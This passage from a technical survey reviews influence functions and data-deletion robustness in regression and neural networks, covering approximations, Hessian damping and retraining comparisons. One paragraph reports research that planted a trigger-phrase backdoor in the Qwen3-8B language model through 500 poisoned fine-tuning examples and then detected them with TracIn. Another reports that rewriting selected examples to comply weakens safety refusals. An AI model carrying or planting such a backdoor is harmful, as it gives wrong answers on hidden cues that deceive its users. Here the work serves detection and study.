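(−100 + 1,000)/(100 + 1,000) = 0.818.

Each outlier has an influence score of only 0.0165, so the predicted slope without all ten is 0.65, but the actual slope is −1. If the analyst deletes the outliers one at a time, the slope goes from 0.818 to 0.8, 0.778, 0.75, 0.714, 0.667, 0.6, 0.5, 0.333, 0 and finally −1. The first deletion lowers it by 0.018 and the last by 1, because the remaining outliers keep the fitted line close to them until few are left, which statisticians call masking. Correcting each score for leverage raises the total predicted change only from 0.165 to 0.18.

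The influence approximation can miss even a single outlier. Huang and colleagues added one point at x = y = 1,000,000 to 1,000 others, which changed the slope of the fitted line from −1 to 1. The new line passed almost exactly through the outlier, so the outlier's residual and influence score were close to zero, and the approximation identified an ordinary point for deletion instead.

They compared several remedies. One is to replace each influence score with the exact effect of deleting that point alone. Another is a greedy search, which deletes the most influential point, refits, recomputes all the scores and repeats. They also tested two optimization methods designed for least squares, NetApprox by Moitra and Rohatgi and an integer program by Freund and Hopkins. The table shows how often each method failed to change the sign in three simulated and three real datasets where deleting at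 most 1% of the points could change it. The running times are from a separate test with 75,000 points and 50 coefficients.

| Method | Failures in six datasets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | 5 | 0.03 seconds |
| Sum of exact single-point effects | 4 | 0.05 seconds |
| Greedy search with influence scores | 1 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy search with exact effects | 0 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 1 | 60 minutes |
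| Integer program | 5 | 4 minutes |
| Integer program with a better starting point | 2 | over an hour with only 10 coefficients |

The failures also occurred in real data. In a sample of 65,539 mouse brain cells, deleting 172 cells reversed the relationship between the activity of two genes. The method that sums influence scores selected 656 cells, and deleting them only lowered the slope from 0.54 to 0.36. Huang and colleagues recommend greedy search with exact effects. They also recommend simple plots of the data, which make high-leverage points easy to see. Greedy search may require too much computation for models that are slow to refit.

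### Exact answers and certified bounds

Greedy search never restores a point after deleting it. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points where the most influential single point does not belong to the most influential set of three, so a greedy search cannot find that set. They avoid the problem with an exact method for regressions with one coefficient. Let rᵢ be the residual at point i. Deleting a set S lowers the slope by exactly

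Σ_S xᵢrᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² − Σ_S xᵢ²),

where Σ_S is a sum over the deleted points and Σ is a sum over all points. For the ten outliers at x = 10, this is 181.8/100 = 1.818, which takes the slope from 0.818 to −1. The linear formula divides the same 181.8 by 1,100 because it ignores the curvature that the deletions remove.

To find the best set of k points, guess a value η for the largest possible drop. A set achieves a larger drop than η if

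Σ_S (xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ²) > η Σ xᵢ².

The left side is largest for the k points with the largest values of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², which are easy to find by sorting. If removing these points produces a larger drop than the guess, that drop becomes the new η, and the procedure repeats until the set no longer changes. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that the final set is optimal. In their tests, the procedure took at most six rounds, and with a million points and 100,000 deletions it finished in under 0.2 seconds.

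They applied the method to the seven microcredit trials. Greedy search often came close to the largest possible change, though it chose different households. In Mongolia, however, the best set for lowering the estimated effect changed abruptly as the number of deletions increased, and greedy search fell increasingly short of the largest possible reduction. The method subtracts the fitted effects of other variables from the data beforehand and does not refit them after a deletion, so its answer is exact for the adjusted data but only approximate for a full refit.

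When the analyst refits several coefficients, a guarantee of robustness is usually an upper bound on the change that deleting any k data points can cause. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, developed an efficient algorithm for computing such bounds for least squares. Earlier methods could find damaging sets but not rule out others, became impractical beyond a few coefficients, or needed strong assumptions about the data. The new bounds are valid for any dataset, and under suitable assumptions they approach the true maximum as the sample grows. Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, tested them on simulated datasets of 1,000 points. With one coefficient and up to 5% of the points deleted, the upper bound was at most 1.3 times a theoretical lower bound. With 200 coefficients, it became very loose when more than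 about 3% of the points were deleted.

### Whether a fragile conclusion is wrong

Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to keep the full-sample result, report its sensitivity next to the standard error, and be more cautious about applying it to other populations. They do not regard fragility as proof of an error. In the Mexican trial, for example, deleting one household reversed the sign of the estimated effect on profit, but the original 95% confidence interval ran from about −16 to 7, so the study had never established the sign. Deleting that household also cut the standard error from 5.9 to 3.2, so it accounted for about 70% of the estimated variance. Deleting 15 households produced a significant positive effect, which is more troubling for anyone who reads the original result as evidence that microcredit does nothing.

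Azar and colleagues studied when fragility should be surprising. They proved that if the data are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution with light tails, deleting k of n observations changes any one least-squares coefficient by at most order (k/n) log(n/k) when k is small compared with n, so the change vanishes if k/n goes to zero. It does not vanish if k is a fixed fraction of n, which agrees with Broderick and colleagues. With one input and an error that both have variance 1, deleting the most influential 1% of the data moves the coefficient by at least about 0.04, however large the sample. If a few deletions have a much larger effect than this theory allows, Azar and colleagues suggest looking for heavy tails, correlated observations or nearly redundant inputs.

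They found heavy tails in the data on cash transfers. In the last period, non-poor households consumed 217 pesos on average, with a standard deviation of 267, but the 26 households whose deletion flipped the sign averaged 2,154. The original study had already removed households that consumed more than 10,000 pesos, and Broderick and colleagues concluded that trimming outliers does not necessarily make a result robust. But that cut-off is about 37 standard deviations above the mean, so it left in many extreme values.

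With Huber's loss, which limits the influence of large residuals, reversing the sign of the estimated effect took 162 deletions instead of 26. The estimate also fell from 21 pesos to 13, and in the previous period from 23 to 11. Azar and colleagues see the larger number of deletions as support for the original finding, but the smaller estimates make that support only partial.

The influential points can also be good data. In Huang and colleagues' dataset of 340 house sales from Ames, Iowa, three houses determine whether a larger swimming pool goes with a higher or a lower price, because hardly any of the houses have a pool. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend inspecting the most influential set, since it may reveal contamination, a wrong model, an unusual subgroup or a genuine effect. To judge whether its influence is excessive, the analyst also needs to know how much influence the most influential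 set has in ordinary samples. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) therefore treats the maximum influence as a random quantity and studies its probability distribution.

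## Neural networks without a unique minimum

The retraining formula requires a stationary point, an invertible Hessian, and a best fit that stays close to the old one when the data change slightly. Trained neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. Researchers use the formula anyway, after replacing the Hessian with a matrix that always has an inverse. This changes what the formula estimates, which accounts for part of the disagreement between influence scores and retraining.

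### Flat directions and unfinished training

A network with two parameters is enough to produce all the problems. One example ignores its input and predicts the product ab of its parameters, with loss ½(ab − y)². If the training values y average 1, every pair with ab = 1 minimizes the expected loss. At a = b = 1, the expected loss has curvature 2 in the direction that raises both parameters equally, and curvature 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally, since the product then stays the same to first order. The Hessian is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse.

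The initial parameters determine which minimum training reaches. Bae and colleagues point out that networks with more parameters than training examples have many global minima, and that gradient descent on a quadratic loss ends at the one closest to the initial parameters. In the small example, all the minima give the same prediction, but two minima of a real network can give the same predictions on the training data and different ones on new data.

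If training stops early, at a = b = 0.5, the prediction is only 0.25. The loss has curvature −0.25 in the direction that raises both parameters and curves upward in other directions, so the Hessian is indefinite. It is invertible here, but the inverse gives the wrong sign. Extra weight on a value of 3 should raise the prediction, but −H⁻¹g_z lowers it at a rate of 5.5.

### The Gauss–Newton matrix and damping

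The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps only the part of the Hessian that cannot curve downward. Let Jᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's output on example i with respect to the parameters, and let Hᵢ be the second derivative of the loss with respect to that output. Then

G = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ′ Hᵢ Jᵢ.

The usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, are convex in the output, so neither the Hᵢ nor G has negative curvature. The full Hessian contains another term, the slope of the loss with respect to the output times the curvature of the output with respect to the parameters. That term is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters or if the network fits every example perfectly.

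G can still be singular, so analysts add a small multiple of the identity matrix and invert G + λI, where λ is called the damping. This scales a direction with curvature σ by 1/(σ + λ) instead of 1/σ. With λ = 0.001, the factor hardly changes for a direction with curvature 1, halves for one with curvature 0.001, and is 1,000 instead of infinite for a flat one. In the unfinished example, the damped formula raises the prediction toward 3 at a rate of 2.74, which at least has the right sign.

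Moving the parameters along a direction that is exactly flat in G leaves the network's output on every training example unchanged to first order, so no training example has a gradient along that direction. The choice of λ therefore matters mostly for directions that are nearly flat. But a very large λ makes the inverse almost proportional to the identity, so the influence score becomes roughly proportional to the dot product of two gradients.

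### Inverting an enormous matrix

A network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Koh and Liang's method for large models needs only products of the matrix with vectors. To find u = (G + λI)⁻¹v, it starts from some vector u and repeats the step

u ← u + α[v − (G + λI)u],

usually with G estimated from a small random batch of data. The step size α must stay below 1/(σ_max + λ), where σ_max is the largest curvature, so the sharpest direction sets the pace and the flat directions lag far behind. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after J steps acts approximately like an additional damping of 1/(αJ). If σ_max is close to 100, α has to be about 0.01. After 1,000 steps the extra damping is still 0.1, a hundred times a nominal λ of 0.001.

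Kronecker-factored approximations avoid the iteration. In a layer that multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, the weight gradient for one example is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If these two vectors are statistically independent, the layer's block of the curvature matrix is the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, an analyst inverts two matrices with a million entries each instead of one with 10¹².

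This method, K-FAC, also ignores the interactions between layers. EK-FAC refines it by keeping the directions that the two small matrices define but remeasuring the curvature along each one. Both methods leave an error that more computation cannot remove, because the independence assumptions hold only approximately. Convolutional layers need further assumptions about how derivatives at different positions in the image are related. These approximations make the methods usable for language models with billions of parameters.

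### Five gaps between influence and retraining

Koh and Liang reported in 2017 that influence estimates agreed with retraining. In 2021 Basu and colleagues concluded that the estimates were often "fragile" and "erroneous" for deep networks, and that their accuracy depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the method of inversion and the test point. Bae and colleagues then asked where the disagreement comes from. They deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and for each deletion built a chain of models that leads from full retraining to the influence estimate:

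1. Retrain without the example from the original starting parameters.
2. Start from the trained parameters instead, and continue training without the example.
3. Add a penalty ½λ‖θ − θ_s‖² for moving away from the trained parameters θ_s.
4. Replace the training loss with a measure of how far the network's outputs have moved from their values at θ_s.
5. Replace the network's outputs with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one.
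6. Compute the influence estimate with the iterative method.

The differences between neighbouring models in the chain are the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, the linearization error and the solver error. Bae and colleagues measured each as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data. The table gives some of the results. Output scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

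| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small fully connected network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, handwritten digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
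| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The linear approximation and the solver account for about 5% of the total in the transformer and almost none of it in the other models. The rest comes from the failed premises and from the damping that compensates for them. More training reduced the non-convergence gap, and a stronger penalty on large parameters reduced all five components. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error. Depth had no strong effect, although Basu and colleagues had found one. More damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap.

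The predicted changes in test loss followed the same pattern. For a fully connected network that classified digits, the correlation between influence estimates and actual changes was −0.55 when retraining started from the original parameters and 0.22 when it started from the trained ones. For ResNet-20 the two correlations were 0.09 and 0.02. Samples of 20 deletions are too small to distinguish most of these correlations from zero. But when Bae and colleagues compared the estimates with the model at step 4, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.81.

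### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues call the parameters at step 4 the proximal Bregman response function. As a function of the weight ε taken away from an example z, it gives the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − ε ℓ(z, θ) + ½λ‖θ − θ_s‖².

Removing the example corresponds to ε = 1/n. Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output on example i, and ℓᵢ the loss as a function of that output. Then Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence between the new and old outputs,

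Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ)) − ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ_s)) − ∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ_s))′ [fᵢ(θ) − fᵢ(θ_s)],

which is the amount by which the loss exceeds its tangent at the old output. For the squared error ½(f − y)², it is half the squared distance between the two outputs, and the label y drops out. The old predictions thus take the place of the labels. A convex loss never lies below its tangent, so Dᵢ is never negative, and it is zero at θ_s. The trained parameters therefore minimize the new objective at ε = 0 even if training stopped long before it reached a minimum of the original loss.

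The damped formula follows by differentiating the stationarity condition, as in the original derivation. The condition is

(1/n) Σ Jᵢ(θ)′ [∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ)) − ∇ℓᵢ(fᵢ(θ_s))] − ε∇ℓ(z, θ) + λ(θ − θ_s) = 0.

At θ_s every square bracket is zero, so the change in Jᵢ contributes nothing to the derivative. The change in the bracket contributes HᵢJᵢ dθ/dε. The derivative of the condition at ε = 0 is therefore (G + λI) dθ/dε − g_z = 0, or

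dθ/dε = (G + λI)⁻¹ g_z.

The Gauss–Newton matrix is exact here, not an approximation to the Hessian. (Bae and colleagues reach the same result through the linearized objective of step 5. Their printed version lacks a factor of ½ in the quadratic term, but the gradient that follows lacks the matching factor of 2, so the two slips cancel.)

If the outputs are linear in the parameters and training has converged, the undamped response function gives the same result as leave-one-out retraining. For the ten values with mean 0.3, it lowers the mean by exactly 0.3 when the outlier is removed. In a deep network, it describes a local edit in which the model is no longer trained to fit z but its predictions otherwise change as little as possible.

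That may be enough for finding suspicious data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digit images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, whether they ranked by the response function or by influence estimates. The response function also leaves out the effect of further training, an effect that is irrelevant to anyone who wants to know what one example did. A more literal way to remove that effect is to continue training twice, with and without the example, and take the difference. In four small networks, influence estimates correlated with this difference at 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single continued run without the example.

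Other users want to know whether a model would have acquired an ability without certain data, for instance to decide whom to pay for the data. The response function is the wrong quantity for them because it penalizes the edited model for departing from the old predictions on any of the training data, including predictions that the deleted example helped to shape. If the example taught the network a general rule, matching those predictions helps to preserve the rule.

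The response function also depends on λ, which the analyst chooses, and on how the network's parameters represent its predictions. In the two-parameter example, (1, 1) and (2, ½) both predict 1. With λ = 1, extra weight on a new value moves the first network's prediction at 67% of the undamped rate and the second's at 81%. If training is unfinished, the gradients don't average to zero, so adding weight to an example is not equivalent to shifting weight toward it from the others. The scores for these two changes differ by the average score over the training set. This difference doesn't affect the ranking of examples, but it can change the sign of a score near zero.

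A close match between the influence score and the response function shows that the linear approximation and the solver work. It is not evidence that the score predicts the result of retraining, which requires a separate test.

### More accurate inverses

Solver error was small in Bae and colleagues' experiments, where they ran up to 10,000 steps of the iterative method and repeated them five times. Researchers rarely do that much computation for larger models. Wang and colleagues combined the two approaches to inversion by using the EK-FAC matrix to rescale each step of the iterative method, so that flat directions converge about as fast as sharp ones. Their method, ASTRA, usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, whereas the plain iteration can take thousands. The same step size worked for ASTRA in all four settings where they compared the two solvers, while the best step size for the plain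 iteration varied by a factor of 100.

They tested the scores against retraining on a larger scale than Bae and colleagues had. They retrained on 100 random halves of the training set, using several random seeds for each half, and averaged the outcomes over seeds for each of 100 test examples. They then summed the influence scores of the examples in each half and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the average outcomes. For GPT-2, an early language model, this required fine-tuning 1,000 models.

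ASTRA's correlations were around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores from several trained models often raised them to 0.6. The largest improvement was for a convolutional network on small colour images, where the correlation rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC alone to 0.6 with ASTRA and averaging. Part of that gain may come from the averaging, but ASTRA also beat EK-FAC for single models in most settings, so some of EK-FAC's inaccuracy came from approximating the inverse poorly rather than from the influence formula itself.

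To find the source of the improvement, Wang and colleagues computed scores using only directions with curvature above 0.1, then 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. The correlation with retraining fell substantially when they discarded the flatter directions. The correlation also kept rising during the iteration after the sharp directions had converged. Stopping the iteration early therefore removes useful information, as does compressing gradients by keeping only high-curvature directions.

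Differences between the tests may explain why the correlation is 0.5 here but was near zero in the work of Bae and colleagues. Replacing one random half of the data with another changes the model far more than deleting one example does, and averaging over seeds removes much of the random variation between training runs. The influence of a single example on a single run may be too small to detect against that variation.

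### Rankings that answer different questions

Two influence scores can disagree even if both are exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separate three choices behind any score: the behaviour it measures, the intervention on the training example, and the process that produces the new model. They varied one choice at a time for a logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, fitted to 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, which has ten classes of clothing. The loss has a unique minimum, which they located to high precision, so none of the disagreement could come from having several minima or an imprecise solution. They ranked 1,000 training images by their influence on each of 1,000 test images. As a check, they repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network on 10,000 colour images from CIFAR-10.

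The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between pairs of rankings. Unrelated rankings have a τ near 0. A logit is a class's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes.

| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
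| Behaviour | Loss and correct-class logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Process | One gradient step and five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Process | One gradient step and inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

Most strikingly, the last row shows that ranking examples by a dot product of gradients has almost nothing in common with the inverse-Hessian ranking, even for a convex model. This dot product approximates the change in test loss after one gradient step on an example, and many attribution methods use it in place of influence because it takes less compute. Heavy damping turns the inverse-Hessian score into a dot product, so λ selects a point between two nearly unrelated rankings, and raising it to stabilize the computation may also change the ranking.

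A nonlinear response would explain the smaller agreement at large weights in the intervention. An extra weight of 0.1 gives one image as much weight as about 2,000 images have in an average over 20,000. In the convolutional network the agreement disappears, and the signs of the two effects match for only 5% to 11% of images, far below the 50% expected by chance. This may be because training was unfinished. Further optimization would then lower the test loss whether the example had gained or lost weight, and because the comparison reverses the sign of one effect, nearly every pair would disagree.

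The choice of behaviour also matters in practical tasks. Li and colleagues gave wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 images, trained a larger network on them, and ranked the training images by how much they harmed predictions on 5,000 trusted images. With the iterative inverse-Hessian method, 65% of the top-ranked tenth had wrong labels when harm was measured by the loss on trusted images, 49% when it was measured by the correct-class logit, and 78% by the hard margin. TracIn, which sums gradient dot products from several points during training, did best with the logit, at 83%, compared with 54% for the loss. Deleting TracIn's top-ranked tenth and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points with the logit and 1.1 points with the loss.

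They also planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a language model. In a fine-tuning set of 5,000 science questions, 500 contained a trigger phrase in a particular context and had a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model gave the wrong answer to 81% of triggered questions. TracIn identified the poisoned examples well when it used the logit of the answer as its measure. Deleting the 500 examples it ranked highest cut this rate to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% for deleting the poisoned examples. TracIn was much less accurate with the average loss over the whole response, presumably because most words in a response are the same whichever answer it gives. Two of the other methods tested, TRAK and LESS, selected few poisoned examples with any of the four measures.

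### Whether influential examples carry the property

If a language model learned a grammatical rule from certain sentences, influence functions should rank those sentences as highly influential. To test this, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus after removing every sentence they could identify as having a chosen property. They kept only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the removed sentences plausibly explained the difference. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property.

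The models had the architecture of GPT-2 and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Four grammatical phenomena served as properties:

- reflexive pronouns that match their subject ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself")
- words such as "anymore" that need a negation
- quantifiers that can follow "there are" ("few" but not "all")
- word order in questions that begin with words such as "which"

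Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the main ranking scored each training sentence by the difference between its influence on the two. Removing the relevant sentences worked as intended in most cases. For words that need a negation, removing them cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Influence functions recovered the properties unevenly. In the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the share of the ten most influential sentences with the target property reached 86% for "there are" quantifiers, up to 51% for question word order and for words that need a negation, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns. The share for reflexive pronouns was significantly higher in models trained on less text, while the amount of text made only a modest difference for the other three phenomena. BM25, a standard keyword search that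 does not use the model, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so a search for the difference returns sentences that contain it. BM25 matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the other two phenomena.

Many of the remaining sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. The test counts such a sentence as a miss even if it influenced the model. Only retraining without these partly relevant sentences could show how much they matter.

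Facts were harder. Sindlinger and colleagues treated each fact as a relation between two entities, such as a capital and its country, and removed the sentences that mentioned both. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common. For facts with at least ten supporting sentences, accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points for a model trained on Wikipedia and 3.7 points for one trained on a general corpus. Only 261 facts for the first model and 52 for the second passed the check that the removed sentences had made the difference.

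At best, 26% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both entities in the Wikipedia model and 35% in the other model. Both figures are far better than chance in a pool of five million sentences. However, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model under K-FAC mentioned only one entity, and 22% of the total, an overlapping group, were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their rescaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large share of the score.

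The choice of curvature approximation also affected accuracy. K-FAC was the most accurate on all four grammatical phenomena. A method called TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Ignoring curvature gave the worst results throughout, in line with what Wang and colleagues found for retraining. The experiment used one random seed per model, so it did not measure how much the rankings vary between training runs.

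### Groups that pull in opposite directions

The linear formula adds up the scores of a group's members, so a total near zero may mean that no member matters or that large effects cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show that the linear estimate is an average of member-by-member responses. They measure the variation lost in this average as half the variance of the members' scores. Groups with more of this variation tended to have larger errors in all three models they tested.

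One experiment took 100 random groups of digit images, each containing 10% of the training data, and split every group into two clusters of images with similar gradients. In one group, the two clusters had opposite effects on several digits. Across all the groups, the median cosine similarity between the two clusters' effects was close to zero, at −0.03.

They corrected the estimate by subtracting the removed examples' share of the curvature, as the leverage correction does for a single point. If the correction can only rescale the original estimate Δ of the parameter change, the best factor is 1/(1 − h), where h is the removed group's share of Δ′(G + λI)Δ. For a random 30% of the data, h would be about 0.3 with little damping, so the uncorrected estimate would be about 30% too small. With two clusters, each gets its own factor, so the correction can change the estimate's direction as well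 as its length.

The table gives the median R² over test examples. R² measures how well the predicted changes in loss match the reference in both size and order, and it equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Share removed | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Fully connected network, digits | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, colour images | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

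The uncorrected sum ranked the groups accurately but had a lower R² than either correction in all three models. However, Choi and colleagues compared the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function, not with retraining, so the error they reduced was the linearization error. Bae and colleagues had found that this error is much smaller than the first three gaps for single examples but rises sharply as more data are removed. The comparison does not include the warm-start gap, which also grows with the share removed.

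### Reweighting and rewriting

Luo and colleagues tested influence scores by retraining models, in the fine-tuning experiments that compared doubling or deleting examples with rewriting their responses. They kept the order of the training data fixed, so reshuffling could not cause the differences between runs. According to the formula, doubling the most helpful examples or deleting the most harmful ones should make a model decline more unanswerable questions, but neither did so reliably. Changing the examples' weights by other amounts did not produce the steady rise or fall that a linear response implies, and the effects were sometimes in the wrong direction.

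Rewriting worked better on examples selected by influence score than on random ones. The formula for an altered training point suggests why, because it predicts the effect of rewriting from the new response's score minus the old one's. Luo and colleagues computed both scores at the end of the original fine-tuning. Replacing a response with an abstention raised the score in every group of examples, and the scores of those that had looked harmful changed sign. An example with a harmful response to an unanswerable question leaves the most room for improvement. When Luo and colleagues instead chose examples whose internal representation in the model was most similar to that of an unanswerable question, rewriting them to abstain had much less effect, probably because many already contained an abstention.

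They repeated the comparison for refusals of dangerous requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. Higher scores on the two safety benchmarks in the table mean safer behaviour.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.937 | 0.841 |
| Double the most helpful examples | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| Delete the most harmful examples | 0.932 | 0.825 |
| Rewrite the most helpful examples to refuse | 0.952 | 0.859 |
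| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.917 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the most helpful examples to comply | 0.514 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.677 | 0.631 |

Both changes of weight should have raised the scores, but they lowered them slightly, by about as much as doubling or deleting random examples changed them. Rewriting examples to refuse raised the already high scores only a little, while rewriting them to comply lowered the scores greatly. On these two benchmarks, selecting the examples by influence score did more damage than selecting them at random. On a third, made up of adversarial requests, random examples lowered safety from 0.792 to 0.346, almost as far as the selected ones, which lowered it to 0.334. Rewriting the most helpful examples to refuse also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

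## Sensitivity averaged over random training runs

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different networks, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Leave-one-out retraining therefore mixes the effect of removing a point with the difference between two random runs. It makes more sense to ask how a change in the data affects the distribution of trained networks, and the expected loss averaged over runs. This can be calculated by differentiating each training run step by step, or by replacing the random runs with a posterior distribution over parameters and differentiating averages over that distribution.

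### Differentiating the training process

Suppose that gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, with learning rate η. On the mixture path, a step is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t, P_ε).

The initial parameters do not depend on ε, but all later ones do. Let r_t be the derivative of θ_t with respect to ε at ε = 0. Differentiating the step gives a recursion that starts from r₀ = 0:

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t − η[∇L(θ_t, Q) − ∇L(θ_t, P)],

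where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the Hessian of the loss on P at θ_t. The second term is the direct push from the changed data at step t. The first carries earlier pushes forward. For a small learning rate, they shrink in directions where the loss curves upward, persist in flat directions and grow where the loss curves downward. Researchers call this unrolled differentiation. With small random batches, the Hessian of the batch replaces H_t, and a training point pushes only at the steps whose batch contains it.

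If training converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian, r_t converges to −H⁻¹g_Q, the retraining formula. The recursion also applies when training stops early or the Hessian has no inverse. For the mean, with η = 0.1 and extra weight on a point at 3, the recursion is r_{t+1} = 0.9r_t + 0.3. The response is 1.95 after 10 steps and 2.98 after 50, approaching 3.

The network that predicts the product ab shows a larger difference. When its training stops at a = b = 0.5, −H⁻¹g_z has the wrong sign. If training starts at a = b = 0.1 and takes very small steps, the unrolled response of the prediction has the right sign at that point and is about 1.4. The response climbs to about 3.3 as training continues, because extra weight on a large value also makes the prediction rise sooner. It then settles at 2, the rate at which the mean of the training values changes.

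Suppose the gradients and the Hessian stay constant for K steps. In a direction with curvature σ, the recursion then multiplies the push by

[1 − (1 − ησ)^K] / σ

instead of 1/σ. With 10,000 steps at η = 0.01, this factor is 1 for a curvature of 1, about 63 instead of 100 for a curvature of 0.01, and 100 instead of infinity for a flat direction. A finite training run therefore has an effect similar to damping. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, built a method called SOURCE on this approximation. It divides training into segments, treats the gradients and Hessians as stationary within each, and needs only six saved copies of the model. It can also distinguish stages of training. An ordinary influence function for a language model assumes that the final parameters are optimal for the pretraining and fine-tuning data together,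 although fine-tuning may have made the model worse on the pretraining data.

### The response of a distribution

Unrolling gives the response of one run. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, apply it to many. They train a set of networks with different random seeds, shift each network's parameters by the predicted effect of removing a training point, and compare the outputs of the original and shifted sets. The comparison can use any of three measures:

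- Mean influence is the change in the average output.
- Variance influence is the change in how much the output varies between runs.
- Wasserstein influence is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of outputs.

The three can pick out different points. In a regression with one input, removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing another hardly changed the average but made predictions vary much more between runs. With networks that classify handwritten digits, the method found images whose removal would make the outputs more consistent between runs, and retraining confirmed the effect.

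Mlodozeniec and colleagues also argue that leave-one-out retraining is a valid but noisy test of influence functions, which would explain the poor agreement between the two. If removing a point shifts the average test loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, then even with 20,000 independent runs on each dataset, with and without the point, the standard error of the difference is as large as the shift. A low correlation with a few retrained models is therefore weak evidence against an estimate of the average effect.

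They prove that unrolling approaches influence functions in long runs of stochastic gradient descent, without requiring a unique minimum. The main conditions are:

- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The Hessian of the training loss and the gradient of the removed point are bounded and change smoothly, and the parameters and their response stay bounded.
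- The run ends at a local minimum, not a saddle point.
- At every local minimum, the removed point's gradient has no component along flat directions, and the curvatures that are not zero stay above some positive number.
- Near the minima, gradient descent with tiny steps converges fast enough.

The response to extra weight on z then approaches −H⁺g_z plus a component along the flat directions, which depends on the run's history and may not converge. The pseudoinverse H⁺ inverts the curvature where it is nonzero and is zero along the flat directions. (The printed recursion omits a factor of n needed to obtain −H⁺g_z.) If the run ends at a saddle point, the response diverges.

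In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled and influence-function predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The additional component hardly mattered there because moving along the flat directions barely changed the predictions.

The second theorem concerns networks drawn with probability proportional to exp(−βL), where β is large enough to concentrate the probability near the global minima. If the removed point has the same loss at every global minimum, shifting each draw by its influence function is the best small shift for reproducing the distribution without the point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the loss differed between minima, removing the point would change their relative probabilities, and small shifts around each minimum could not reproduce that change. A network that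 fits every training value exactly under squared error meets the condition, but then every training gradient is zero, so every influence is also zero.

### The exact derivative of one run

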